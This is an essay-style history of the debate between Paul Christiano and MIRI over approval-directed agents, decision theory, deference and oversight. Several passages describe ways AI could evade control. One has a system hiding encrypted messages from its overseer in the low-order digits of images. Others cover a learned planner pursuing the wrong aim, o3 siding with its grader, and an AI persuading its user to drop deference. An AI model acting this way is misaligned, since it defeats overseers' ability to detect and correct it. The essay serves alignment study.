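Christiano accepted that some of MIRI's other problems would remain. Designers still have to specify who "the user" is, which he considered closely related to what MIRI called ontology identification. Soares and Fallenstein explain that problem with a machine that has to make diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine's model of physics doesn't contain atoms, it has to work out what in the model counts as diamond. An approval-directed agent has the same difficulty in identifying its user. He thought this was a natural question about how learning works, and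 that goal-directed designs also had to answer it.

MIRI could reply that a system which searches for highly rated actions is internally goal-directed, so a theory of rational agency is still needed. Christiano thought a flawed theory inside the agent would do serious harm only if the flaw caused irreversible trouble during a single action. The best example he could find was extortion, in which someone might run many copies of the part of the AI that manages its memory, in settings that reward forgetting, and so induce the real one to forget a critical fact. He thought this was worth remembering but not a strong reason to study rational agency. He called the hope that the theory would suggest powerful, easily analysed algorithms a "long shot".

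This is a good answer for an agent that chooses one small action at a time, but an agent that spends a year on one action has plenty of time to make an irreversible mistake about decision theory. Rice also raised a doubt about the mathematics. The agent isn't supposed to search every option for the highest score, because Hugh would disapprove of such a search, but nobody had specified what it should do instead.

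### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows that whether the agent really avoids committing to a decision theory depends on how Hugh produces his ratings.

A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A forecaster with 99% accuracy has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

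In evidential decision theory, the choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × £1,000,000 = £990,000, and taking both has 0.01 × £1,000,000 + £1,000 = £11,000, so the agent should take one. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both, because the forecaster has already acted and nothing the agent does can change the contents. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both gets £1,000 more.

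Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, later analysed approval-directed agents in problems of this kind. He pointed out that the overseer uses a decision theory to rate actions, and the agent uses its own to seek a high rating. Which of the two determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer bases the rating on.

Suppose Hugh rates each choice by how much money he expects it to bring in, and he hasn't seen inside the opaque box. If he reasons evidentially, he rates one box at 990,000 and two boxes at 11,000, and the agent takes one box. If he reasons causally and thinks the million is as likely to be there as not, he rates one box at 500,000 and two at 501,000, and the agent takes both. The agent's own decision theory makes no difference, because the ratings are already fixed and the agent only has to pick the higher one.

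Suppose Hugh opens the box before he rates anything and bases his ratings on how much money is there. He has no uncertainty left, so his decision theory doesn't affect the ratings. The agent has to forecast what he will find, so it faces Newcomb's problem itself, with ratings in place of pounds.

| What Hugh rates | Whose reasoning matters | Rating for one box | Rating for both | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
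| The choice, before seeing inside | Hugh's, evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |
| The choice, before seeing inside | Hugh's, causal | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both |
| The money, after opening the box | The agent's, evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |
| The money, after opening the box | The agent's, causal | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both |

The "no commitment" claim holds when Hugh judges an action by what was known at the time, which is one of the two repairs Christiano recommended for the bridge. If Hugh instead waits for the result, the designers have committed to a decision theory, perhaps without noticing.

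The training method can determine whether an agent takes one box or both in Newcomb's problem. An ordinary learner that gets ratings only for its own actions would learn to take one box, because that earns £990,000 on average and taking both earns £11,000. Christiano's agent, Arthur, compares actions by how the same overseer, Hugh, would rate each. If Hugh has looked in the box, he always rates taking both £1,000 higher, so Arthur takes both. Decoupled approval, the DeepMind method that rates a separately drawn action, would also teach an agent to take both. The safeguard that keeps Arthur from hacking Hugh therefore also makes Arthur reason causally whenever Hugh rates by results.

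Newcomb's problem is contrived, but Soares and Fallenstein thought real agents would often deal with others who predict them well. AI systems that run as many copies certainly face versions of it. Even so, as long as Hugh keeps control, he can reverse a choice of this kind by changing how he rates actions, though he would first have to notice the problem.

### Predicting someone who makes plans

Jessica Taylor recorded a conversation between the two sides in "Notes from a Conversation on Act-Based and Goal-Directed Systems". On 5 March 2016, MIRI listed the notes among its forum's new posts, so they probably date from February.

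MIRI's argument, which Taylor attributed mainly to Nate Soares, begins with an agent that has to predict what Hugh would do or say. Because Hugh makes plans, designers who trust the predictor need some account of why it works on a planner. It might simulate Hugh physically, but that takes far too much computation. More likely, it infers Hugh's goals and uses its own planning ability to work out how he would pursue them. In that case the predictor contains a planner with its own way of making decisions under uncertainty, and the designers still face the problem they hoped to avoid.

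One participant didn't see why planners were special. Nobody gives a weather model built-in "weather faculties", and a neural network could likewise learn to predict a planner without being programmed to plan. People also seem to plan using the neural networks in their brains.

Taylor answered with the example of a person who thinks about a question for two weeks. A network might predict a minute's thought by recognising patterns. To predict two weeks of it, the system would have to choose which thoughts are worth having about as well as the person does, for example when deciding how to split a mathematical problem into parts. It would then be a competent planner whose reasoning nobody understands, and it might misjudge the person's aim. If so, it could predict well throughout training and occasionally produce a skilful plan for the wrong purpose.

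She eventually agreed that training could produce a planner without anyone understanding planning. She still argued that a perfectly accurate predictor of Hugh would be safe but a fairly accurate one might not be, and that real predictors would be only fairly accurate. She said she wasn't completely convinced by this argument and was trying to put it in its strongest form. The argument gave her a reason to like Christiano's idea of approving the agent's internal steps, since supervised planning would look more like planning that people understand.

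Another participant thought a predictor could correct a bad decision theory like any other bias. If a model's decision theory makes it predict people badly, a similar model with a better theory will predict them better, and the system will come to rely on it after seeing cases that distinguish the two. Taylor worried about how many models this would take. If models can differ in twenty yes-or-no ways, covering every combination takes about a million, whereas a system that could correct one feature at a time would need to consider only twenty changes. The reply was that a wrong decision theory is a mild kind of failure, and a design that can't survive it has no hope of surviving a malicious one.

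A similar argument appears in the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses what to do for its results. One contributor argues that in very hard domains the best predictor will probably be a consequentialist, because hard domains favour general methods and consequentialist reasoning is unusually general. Another looks at what training rewards. Once developers put a predictor *m* to use, its predictions affect events, so new data come from a distribution Pₘ that depends on *m*. The next round of training looks for a predictor μ that minimises

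Lₘ(μ) = E[L(μ(*y*), *x*)],

where *y* is what the predictor sees, *x* is what then happens, *L* measures the error, and the pairs come from Pₘ. The formula scores μ on data that *m* influenced, so μ gains nothing in that round from any influence of its own. Training therefore doesn't directly reward a predictor for steering the world to make it easier to predict. A planner that arises inside the predictor for other reasons is a separate danger, and this formula doesn't exclude it.

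### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered Taylor's notes at length and granted most of MIRI's argument. He agreed that people use something like goal-directed reasoning on every hard problem, if only to decide what to think about next. He cited a rule of thumb that developers can directly train a network to do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second, but predicting an intelligent person over longer periods almost certainly requires a planner. Relying on such a predictor therefore doesn't simplify the problem, and building one carries as many chances of disaster as building any general AI. The risk is worse if planning emerges from a blind search instead of deliberate design, because nobody knows how the planner works.

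Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about what this meant for research, mainly because of deference. He thought Yudkowsky imagined an agent that behaves well in the long run because it started with the right settings, whereas he imagined one that starts with wrong settings and ends up with good ones because it defers to people. He considered this a central advantage of act-based agents and thought nobody had offered a strong response to it.

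A critic might say that the wrong settings could cause a disaster before anyone corrects them. Philosophers have already found surprises such as Pascal's mugging and the idea that a future superintelligence might blackmail people today, and there may be more. Christiano gave this argument some weight but pointed out that people could make the same mistakes without AI. He thought such questions were much less urgent than AI control unless decisions about AI involve a long-term commitment.

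Christiano's second complaint was that Yudkowsky hadn't thought deeply about systems that use reinforcement learning to learn how to think. Yudkowsky often remarked that safety research aimed at deep learning wouldn't carry over to extremely powerful AI. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky avoided discussing the most plausible case, in which deep learning is a central ingredient of powerful AI.

The third disagreement was about which problem to work on first. Nobody knew how to align existing RL systems, and Christiano wanted to solve that problem, or try as hard as possible, before turning to difficulties that future techniques might bring. He argued that researchers make faster progress with a concrete model to study, and that their work would matter far more if powerful AI arrived soon. As he understood it, Yudkowsky thought that future techniques would bring the most important difficulties,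 and that aligning systems of the existing kind was probably very difficult or impossible anyway.

He also gave a reason for MIRI's work that he didn't rebut, which is that if people don't understand good decision-making, the algorithms they do understand will tend to lose to algorithms they don't. This matters for his plan to make aligned systems competitive.

The two sides also disagreed about learning more generally. On Arbital, the writer who gave the pink cars example wanted to turn almost every item on a list of alignment problems into an ordinary learning problem, and thought the other side simply didn't expect the learning to be easy.

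### Inferring a utility function from behaviour

One commenter in a related discussion proposed defining mathematically what it means for a physical agent to have a certain value system, then using the definition to extract human values from observations of people, rather than waiting for a complete theory or relying on approval. The commenter doubted that anyone should trust short-term preferences, and compared optimising them to giving an ape the controls of nuclear missiles. Optimising for approval seemed to the commenter less dangerous than building an agent with goals in the physical world, but might produce ideas so persuasive that they spread like a virus.

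The difficulty is that people often act against their own interests. Suppose a patient usually chooses homeopathic pills but chooses conventional medicine when he has time to think through trial results. The commenter would model the patient's mistakes as the result of limited thinking time and bad starting beliefs. The method would then give more weight to his considered choices and infer that he wants whatever treatment works.

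Taylor objected that nobody could tell whether such a procedure had given the wrong answer, so researchers would have to get all of cognitive science right on the first attempt, including the decision theory and the prior. But they can check short-term predictions of what a person will do, so a somewhat mistaken model is probably fine.

Christiano doubted that a person has a utility function to extract. A person's preferences may conflict, change over time, depend on the available options, and settle differently depending on the order in which the person thinks about them. Christiano asked what the method would find in a committee. The commenter gave a partial answer, that if the members bargain efficiently, so that no other policy would suit one of them better without suiting another worse, the committee behaves as if it maximised a weighted average of their utilities. Christiano replied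 that real committees rarely bargain efficiently. To find out what such a committee wants, the method would have to work out how the committee would reflect, as his own 2012 scheme did.

They also disagreed about training. The commenter hoped to train the system on simulated agents whose values the designers knew, then apply it to people. Christiano thought this would require simulated agents that the system couldn't tell apart from people. A system can see that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve them the way people do, so the simulated agents would have to solve them too. The same goes for any ability that is easier to check than to copy. Developers who could simulate such agents would already have powerful AI and would have needed a way to align it.

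The commenter came to accept that people might solve the problem without a theory of agents in the physical world, but then reported a strong argument that they couldn't. Taylor thought such a theory was useful and might well be part of a full solution, but that inferring human values with it would take much more work.

### Dewey weighs the two programmes

Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, compared the two programmes in 2017. His organisation funded MIRI, and he had spent many hours with colleagues trying to write down the best case for its theoretical work. The version he found most convincing was the general argument that people who don't understand how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

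He agreed that AIXI and existing decision theories were unsatisfactory, but he doubted that better ones would apply to real systems. He couldn't find a case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix its faults. AIXI came closest, and two accomplished machine learning researchers told him it had inspired them, but MIRI hoped for much more than that. He put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%.

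Few AI researchers supported the work either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey knew that this kind of evidence could be misleading. Few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on philosophical decision theory, but he thought it was a very significant advance because a few who had examined it closely had told him so. He knew of no similar group of AI researchers who had examined the rest of MIRI's work closely and been impressed.

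Relying heavily on Christiano's posts, he found it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If people approve each step of a system's reasoning, the system can reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people endorsed. Such systems could also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations. He was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising. He thought even a mature version of MIRI's theory had only about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems.

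He still wanted MIRI to continue at about its current size, because he thought that hardly anyone else would do the work if it stopped and that a 10% chance of a significant contribution was worth paying for. He called his own arguments for learning from people "pretty loose" and noted that little research had tested them.

Soares thought Dewey had summarised MIRI's reasons decently, but he made one of them more specific. The worry was that choices that look small early on can make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing the string's length. Programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes. He also said that a serious flaw would most likely lead to an AI that doesn't work, or one so obviously misaligned that its developers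 would not release it.

The C example is a better objection to Christiano than it may seem. Programmers would happily correct the old choice, but too much software depends on it. An AI system that wants Hugh to correct its mistakes removes one obstacle to correction, but it is still hard to change something that everything else relies on.

Dewey asked which failures the theory would prevent. MIRI replied that individual research problems did not correspond to individual failures. It expected that a better understanding of what would happen if an agent acted differently, for example, would help with many foreseeable failures, including deception. Basic science often works this way, but the lack of a direct match made the programme hard to judge from outside.

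### Yudkowsky's critique and after

MIRI's *May 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced that half the team would work on advanced systems inspired by neural networks, so MIRI no longer relied on theory alone. Yudkowsky's critique of May 2018 was therefore more about what learning could achieve than about whether to study learning systems.

He thought Christiano assumed that powerful training could produce a system that does the intended thing and nothing else. He argued that people can mark the limits of good behaviour only with examples, and that an optimiser strong enough to reproduce human thought within those limits would be too powerful to be assumed a neutral tool, as gradient descent can be. He accepted that deference was probably simpler than the whole of human values, but expected it to be very hard to learn from labelled data because it is an "anti-natural" way for a mind to work, whereas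 a simple goal fits naturally with competent planning. He had made a narrower version of this case in the argument about whether act-based agents tolerate errors.

Christiano's crater argument was a partial answer, because it requires an agent to learn deference only well enough to want its mistakes corrected. The dispute had narrowed to whether a learner tends to become more or less deferential, which neither side could settle by argument.

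The question came up again in 2021, when the alignment researcher Richard Ngo raised several possibilities with Yudkowsky. One was a system, close to an act-based agent, that plans effectively towards goals about the plans themselves, such as deference to a user, rather than outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that such a mind is possible but hard to build, because these constraints work against the reasoning that makes the system useful.

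Since then, developers have built general planners without settling MIRI's questions about decision theory or logical uncertainty. Through training, language models learned to break down long problems, much as one participant in the 2016 discussion expected. This is strong evidence against the claim that people must understand planning to build a planner. Taylor's worry still stands that the result might aim at something slightly different from what its designers intended, as o3 did when it came to side with its grader. Christiano was right that learning systems deserved attention first. Studying such systems has helped researchers find unwanted aims, though not yet exclude them.

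Yudkowsky and Soares remain pessimistic. In a book published in September 2025, they argued that training gives AI systems drives that nobody chose, and they called for an international halt. Others hope that training can shape how a system thinks, so that it doesn't simply pursue outcomes. In a recent online exchange about the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, one participant suggested that the disagreement depended on which of these two kinds of system future AI would naturally resemble. The other replied that the nature of any particular system didn't matter, because goal-directed reasoning is so powerful in general. That power is a reason to expect that someone will eventually build goal-directed systems, but it doesn't show that an act-based system can't be built or that it would have to become goal-directed.

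## How AI risk researchers responded at the time

Between 2014 and 2016, Christiano's posts met with friendly interest and some serious objections in a few small comment threads. Yudkowsky, Taylor and Wei Dai argued with him at length, but few other readers gave his proposals as much attention. Nobody seems to have published a full rejection of them in that period, but hardly anyone outside MIRI and Christiano's circle developed them.

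| Where | When | Comments on the proposals | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum | December 2014 | 3 | Warm |
| LessWrong, under the announcement of the first post | December 2014 | About 25, including 7 or 8 by Christiano | Curious, with pointed objections |
| LessWrong, under a later round-up of his work | Late 2014 or 2015 | About 6 | Warm and practical |
| LessWrong, in a thread about AlphaGo | March 2016 | About 12 | Sceptical |
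| LessWrong, under an essay on Pascal's mugging | Late 2015 or after | About 8 | Sympathetic but doubtful |

### The first readers

One commenter on MIRI's forum called the idea "a really interesting proposal" and a promising direction, and said that their more critical line-by-line notes on Medium didn't reflect their overall opinion. Another comment pointed out that the overseer could choose his ratings so that the agent behaved like an "oracle", which only answers questions, or like an ordinary tool. The third comment suggested showing the post to Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong.

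The longest exchange on LessWrong was about whether Arthur would behave like an AIXI that looks one step ahead. Another reader brought up the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone with consistent preferences about gambles acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The reader thought Christiano was proposing to learn a utility function over actions instead of outcomes. The two should be related, since the value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The reader found it odd that learning about actions should lead to better outcomes than learning about outcomes directly, and wondered whether a theorem could be proved about this.

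Christiano replied that the theorem added little, because an agent never has to gamble over its own actions and can take the one it wants. He accepted the broader point and compared it with two ways of learning Go. A program can learn to copy the moves people play, or it can infer what the players are trying to achieve and pursue that. He thought most AI researchers considered the second method harder but more reliable in new situations. His own proposal seemed to be a different case, and he thought the comparison deserved more work.

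Another reader compared approval-direction with deontological ethics, which judges acts by rules and duties instead of results. The parallel is loose, since the overseer can rate an act by the results he expects from it. The reader also wondered about a version based on virtue ethics, in which the agent would try to have the utility function its overseer would want it to have.

One reader, who considered the post "a very important contribution", worried that an AI simulating its overseer might contain a conscious copy of him, though the reader expected most such copies not to have bad lives. The same reader also worried that goal-directed AIs would overtake approval-directed ones. Another reader doubted that people and machines would share concepts like "approval" unless something forced them to see the world in similar ways, and feared that programming the concepts in would limit what the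 AI could discover.

A reader of *Recent AI safety work* made the most practical suggestion, which was to predict approval with logistic regression. This method multiplies each fact about a case by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose Hugh has approved or rejected a few hundred purchases, and the fitted model starts at 2, subtracts 0.01 for each pound spent, and subtracts 3 if he can't get a refund. A refundable £50 train ticket scores 1.5, or an 82% chance of approval. A non-refundable £300 flight scores −4, or about a 2% chance.

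The reader wanted to start with test cases and move gradually to harder ones. Such a forecast would be useful to people long before anyone used it to guide an AI. Developers could also build a large database of past decisions, or have the system invent situations and submit its proposed actions to good moral reasoners many thousands of times. Another comment suggested that the system constantly check whether its actions were legal, since many imagined AI disasters involve breaking the law early on.

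Nobody in the thread reported building any of this. The suggestion to collect thousands of human judgements on invented cases resembles how developers later trained language models. However, a logistic regression on a few facts would have been far too crude for the job. For example, it would reject the £300 flight even if Hugh would miss his own talk without it.

### Arbital

Arbital hosted copies of Christiano's posts but had very few users. Alexei Andreev, who wrote the site's original code, recounts in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that MIRI's staff got access to a private version at the end of 2015, and that it took many months for anyone there except Yudkowsky to start using it. At its height, the site had about a dozen regular writers, mostly explaining mathematics, and perhaps 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom followed links from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem.

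The comments on Christiano's posts therefore came from a tiny group, with Yudkowsky and Ryan Carey among the named critics. Yudkowsky answered the posts in detail, so he clearly didn't ignore them. In one exchange on Arbital, the defender of act-based agents who had given the example of the pink cars set out four reasons to treat alignment problems as learning problems first:

- How hard a system finds it to learn something, such as avoiding large side effects, is an empirical question.
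- A vague philosophical issue becomes a precise technical one once it means getting a higher reward in a particular training environment.
- People in the future will have better learning systems, so researchers should now concentrate on whatever learning can't address.
- Hand-coded solutions have a poor record against learned ones. Even reasoning about probability looked like something that agents should learn for themselves.

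Yudkowsky's main fear was that nobody would be able to test the disagreement before it mattered. If simple systems misbehaved, the other side could say that better prediction would fix this, and Yudkowsky would reply that the world might end first. If simple systems behaved well, he could say that the test cases were too similar to the training cases. He also suspected that the two sides disagreed about how likely people were to "die like squirrels" if they used a system whose workings they didn't understand. But he wrote that he was "not against trying both approaches in parallel".

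### The AlphaGo thread

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The match made some people on LessWrong wonder whether MIRI should change its approach. In *alphago versus lee sedol*, a commenter replied that MIRI had always been at a disadvantage because it had few resources and could only use AI designs that it could predictably make safe. The commenter knew of only one other approach that was "somewhat developed", Christiano's, and linked to the ALBA post, which was about two weeks old. They were "pretty skeptical" of it but admitted that they might be too skeptical about everything.

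Christiano asked what the sceptic's main objection was, since in earlier discussions it had usually been about philosophy. An AI acting for people has to deal with unsettled questions, such as how much weight to give to animals or future generations. Christiano thought it could do this without knowing the answers, as long as it wanted to defer to people's views and had a rough idea of how they would like to reflect and handle uncertainty in the meantime.

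The sceptic thought that even this was very hard to train. The AI would have to resist false but persuasive arguments, and in ALBA the first agent would have to help train its successor despite being less capable than a human. The sceptic guessed that the share of people who could oversee such a process was probably zero. Christiano wanted a scheme that a significant fraction of people could use, perhaps as many as could learn to write a compiler.

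But he didn't expect most users to oversee anything themselves. He compared the arrangement to M, an assistant Facebook was then testing, in which human trainers worked alongside the software. The trainers made sure M did what they wanted, and users trusted the trainers to want what the users wanted.

This led to the new objection that users would be at the mercy of the trainers and their far more capable AI systems. The sceptic feared unfair trades or outright theft, and would be tempted to choose a less safe AI that at least claimed to serve its user directly. Christiano replied that people already depend on cars, programs and investments they don't understand. A user who has no part in developing an AI can't inspect it, and so depends on the developer whatever the design. A company that stole from its users would face legal consequences, as it would now. This is a fair answer as long as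 courts can still detect and punish the theft, which would be much harder if the company's AI were more capable than anything the courts had.

The discussion then returned to deference. Christiano imagined an employee who was bad at philosophy but thought a hundred times faster than he did, and saw no reason why the employee couldn't defer to him on philosophical questions. The sceptic asked how the employee would know which questions were philosophical, since most people don't realise they should be uncertain about ethics or decision theory, and an AI that had learned the known philosophical problems might not recognise a new one.

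The sceptic also worried about time pressure and asked what Christiano would do in the following scenario. Christiano's AI receives a proposal from a trading partner to merge their two AI systems. The message includes a new design, arguments that it is safer, more efficient and fair to both owners, and a claim that Christiano's bargaining power is falling with every second he waits. His AI finds no obvious flaw, but it can't evaluate some of the arguments and asks him to decide. It warns him not to read them himself, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might take over his mind.

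Christiano answered that if the AI can learn good enough answers to such questions, people can supply their philosophical views during training, when nobody is in a hurry. If it can't, he didn't see how any other design would avoid the time pressure. He liked the example because he hadn't thought of bargaining skill as a competitive advantage, and he wanted to think about it more. He still didn't expect the loss to be large. He also didn't see how a philosophical mistake could make people lose control of their AI, unless a philosophical argument led them to give it up, as in the merger.

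His answer works best for questions that people foresee. Trainers can't give their views on a problem that nobody has recognised, which is the kind the sceptic had asked about. Counterfactual oversight would eventually bring some new cases to a person's attention, but probably too late for an urgent decision.

The sceptic also worried that deferring to people might have drawbacks, and that an AI could offer its user an apparently good argument for replacing deference with a fixed goal, which perhaps few users would resist. The sceptic's other worry was that an AI that faithfully served someone with confident but mistaken views could help that person do enormous harm.

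Christiano regarded the second of these as a separate problem. Handing control to AI systems might permanently distort what society values, and he considered this the largest existential risk "by a fair margin". Better philosophy would also help people make good decisions, but he thought a method that solved both problems would be at most twice as good as one that solved only the more important problem. The sceptic thought the problems were linked, because someone with unjustified confidence in their philosophical views would see no reason to keep an AI that deferred to their later judgement. They didn't resolve the disagreement.

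Another commenter briefly pointed out that ALBA might still be vulnerable to blackmail, as Christiano's earlier proposal had been.

### How long philosophy can wait

Christiano had a similar conversation under an essay by Yudkowsky on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous rewards. He wrote that he had become much less interested in this and similar questions because people could build act-based agents without answering them. A commenter agreed that act-based agents needed fewer philosophical answers, but expected them to lose to fully autonomous AI systems, because dependence on humans would probably be a serious weakness in at least one important area, such as warfare, cooperation or space travel.

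Christiano didn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage compared with an ordinary RL agent, though he thought an imitation learner would be. He expected people to be able to tolerate human checking if it added less than 1% to the cost. The other person preferred an AI that could correct its philosophical mistakes without help, perhaps by learning from examples of people doing philosophy, but called this "a long shot" too.

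They also disagreed about when the answers would be needed. Christiano guessed that humanity would get to do many centuries' worth of thinking first. He measured this in "subjective time", the amount of thinking done. If AI systems did most of the thinking and worked a hundred times faster than people, two hundred subjective years would pass in two calendar years. Christiano estimated that the economy would double five to ten times over those two hundred subjective years, becoming 32 to about 1,000 times larger. He thought technological change on that scale could eventually make philosophical errors catastrophic, but called his estimate of the timing "a pretty wild guess".

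The other person suggested that philosophical errors had already done harm. In their example, countries might have built large nuclear arsenals with too few safeguards partly because they cared too little about distant strangers and future people. Christiano thought better philosophy would reduce the risk of nuclear war only slightly, and that greater peace and stability would reduce it far more.

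In a 2017 comment on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Taylor's review of ALBA, Wei Dai described two ways to become confident in an AI's reasoning. One was to understand what good reasoning is and why the AI's method achieves it, which seemed impossible to him if the AI contained a learned part that nobody understood. The other was to show that the AI reaches roughly the same conclusions as a group of people thinking in ideal conditions, but he doubted that anyone could gather enough evidence for this in time.

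Christiano replied that the AI had to be competent and help people stay in control while they worked out what they wanted, but it didn't need to share their considered values. He said he would happily use a toaster that he had watched an ordinary engineer design, without any philosophical theory of how engineers design toasters. Dai answered that a toaster plainly should not influence anyone's reasoning, and that people can check the answers of a program that solves logic problems. He said a learned system that does part of the reasoning is different, because it may be very hard to show that it is safe for that purpose.

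### Institutions

In the ALBA post, Christiano credited support from a grant by the Future of Life Institute (grant number 2015-143898), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute started its AI safety grant programme in 2015, mostly with money from Elon Musk, and funded 37 projects in the first round.

MIRI took up the ideas most directly. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited six of Christiano's posts. They thanked him for "seeding many of the initial ideas" and said he had strongly influenced two of their eight research topics, robust human imitation and informed oversight.

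They treated both topics as unsolved. On imitation, they observed that a system might need a detailed psychological model of an engineer to design a jet engine as the engineer would, and that building this model might be much harder than learning engineering directly. One possible training method uses a second system to distinguish the imitator's answers from human ones. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers.

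Taylor and colleagues gave an example of oversight that is harder for Christiano's proposal than the copied essay. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to check that A isn't hiding messages to a third system, C. The least important digits of an honest picture look random. A can replace them with a message encrypted so that only C can read it, and they will still look random. B therefore can't detect the message from the picture, even if B is much smarter than A. So extra intelligence doesn't guarantee that an overseer can judge an agent's output. Watching A make the picture might still help, and so might a report from A on what it did. But Taylor and colleagues didn't know what a report would have to contain to expose kinds of cheating that nobody had thought of.

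*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the other important paper of 2016, was published in June. Christiano wrote it with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and three other machine learning researchers, several of them at Google. One of its five problems is "scalable oversight", which it illustrates with an office-cleaning robot. Someone could spend hours inspecting each room, but nobody would do that after every clean, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to collect, such as whether the user can see any dirt. The paper suggests semi-supervised RL as one approach, which ALBA also needed to keep its training practical.

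Taylor and colleagues distinguished scalable oversight from informed oversight. Scalable oversight, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described it, concerns feedback that takes too many resources to provide. Informed oversight concerns complex systems that might deceive their overseer, even if feedback is easy to provide. So a wider audience of machine learning researchers encountered the oversight problem in a form with less emphasis on deception.

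Christiano also took the ideas to OpenAI, where, according to AXRP, he eventually ran the language model alignment team. The move probably advanced the ideas more than any of the comment threads did, because he could test them on neural networks with colleagues who knew how to train them.

The Future of Humanity Institute was slower to respond, although its founder, Bostrom, had introduced indirect normativity, which the first post built on. No published reply from Bostrom is known, and Armstrong did not criticize ALBA until 2017. Two Oxford researchers worked on *Trial without Error* that year. Christiano later became a research associate at the institute.

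Machine learning researchers without ties to the AI risk community seem to have said nothing in public about approval-directed agents before 2017. This included those working on learning from human ratings, even though Knox and Stone's Tetris program had followed nearly the same rule since 2008. In the AI risk community, Taylor and colleagues did make the connection, describing Knox and Stone's work as an early framework for studying approval-directed agents.

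### Why so few people took it up

Machine learning researchers mainly read papers with experiments, which probably explains most of their silence about Christiano's posts. The posts had no experiments and appeared on a personal blog, and Christiano kept changing the proposal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered some of the same concerns in a paper that suggested experiments, and researchers still use its term "scalable oversight" for the general problem. The reputations of Christiano's coauthors must have helped too.

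LessWrong readers were used to long blog posts, so their response needs another explanation. After trying to build a discussion site, Andreev concluded that the community could produce great insights, but mostly through individual effort, and that good posts rarely led to long conversations. Christiano's case fits this fairly well. He had long conversations with three or four people, in several places, and repeatedly had to defend the idea of deferring on philosophy.

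MIRI had other priorities, and its support would have had limited influence on machine learning researchers. In the AlphaGo thread, someone suggested that MIRI should study neural networks and predict which safety problems they would make easier or harder. Someone else replied that MIRI had built its reputation among decision theorists and mathematicians. In their view, MIRI would have to rely on its judgement to persuade machine learning researchers, since it had little proof or evidence to offer them, and those researchers had little incentive to stop racing for the next milestone.

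Taylor's 2017 review suggests another obstacle, which is that researchers who rejected the strategy behind the programme would have had less reason to work on its parts. She wrote that ALBA had significantly improved her understanding of alignment but was "seriously incomplete" and difficult to take further in theory. She also saw the programme as a strategy that rested on assumptions about the world. In her deliberately simplified version, most powerful people and organisations start with good values, and they stay competitive by copying the methods of bad actors while using the results for good ends. She doubted several of these assumptions, including that someone's values would survive gaining a lot of power. Christiano accepted most of her description, but said he didn't assume that powerful actors were unable to cooperate.

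Nobody tested the full scheme because nobody in 2015 could train helpers that would discuss a proposal with their overseer. Simple systems that learned from approval were already feasible, as the reader who suggested logistic regression had said. But the community mostly lacked people who both cared about Christiano's question and knew how to train neural networks. He found such colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the first large experiment followed in 2017.

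Later researchers have viewed the original idea more favourably than its first audience did. The MONA paper acknowledged the 2014 proposal in 2025, and the 2026 essay for sceptics of amplification and distillation favoured it over the training scheme that Christiano built around it. The objections about philosophy have been harder to follow up, because an experimenter can only test whether an AI system notices problems the experimenter already knows about.
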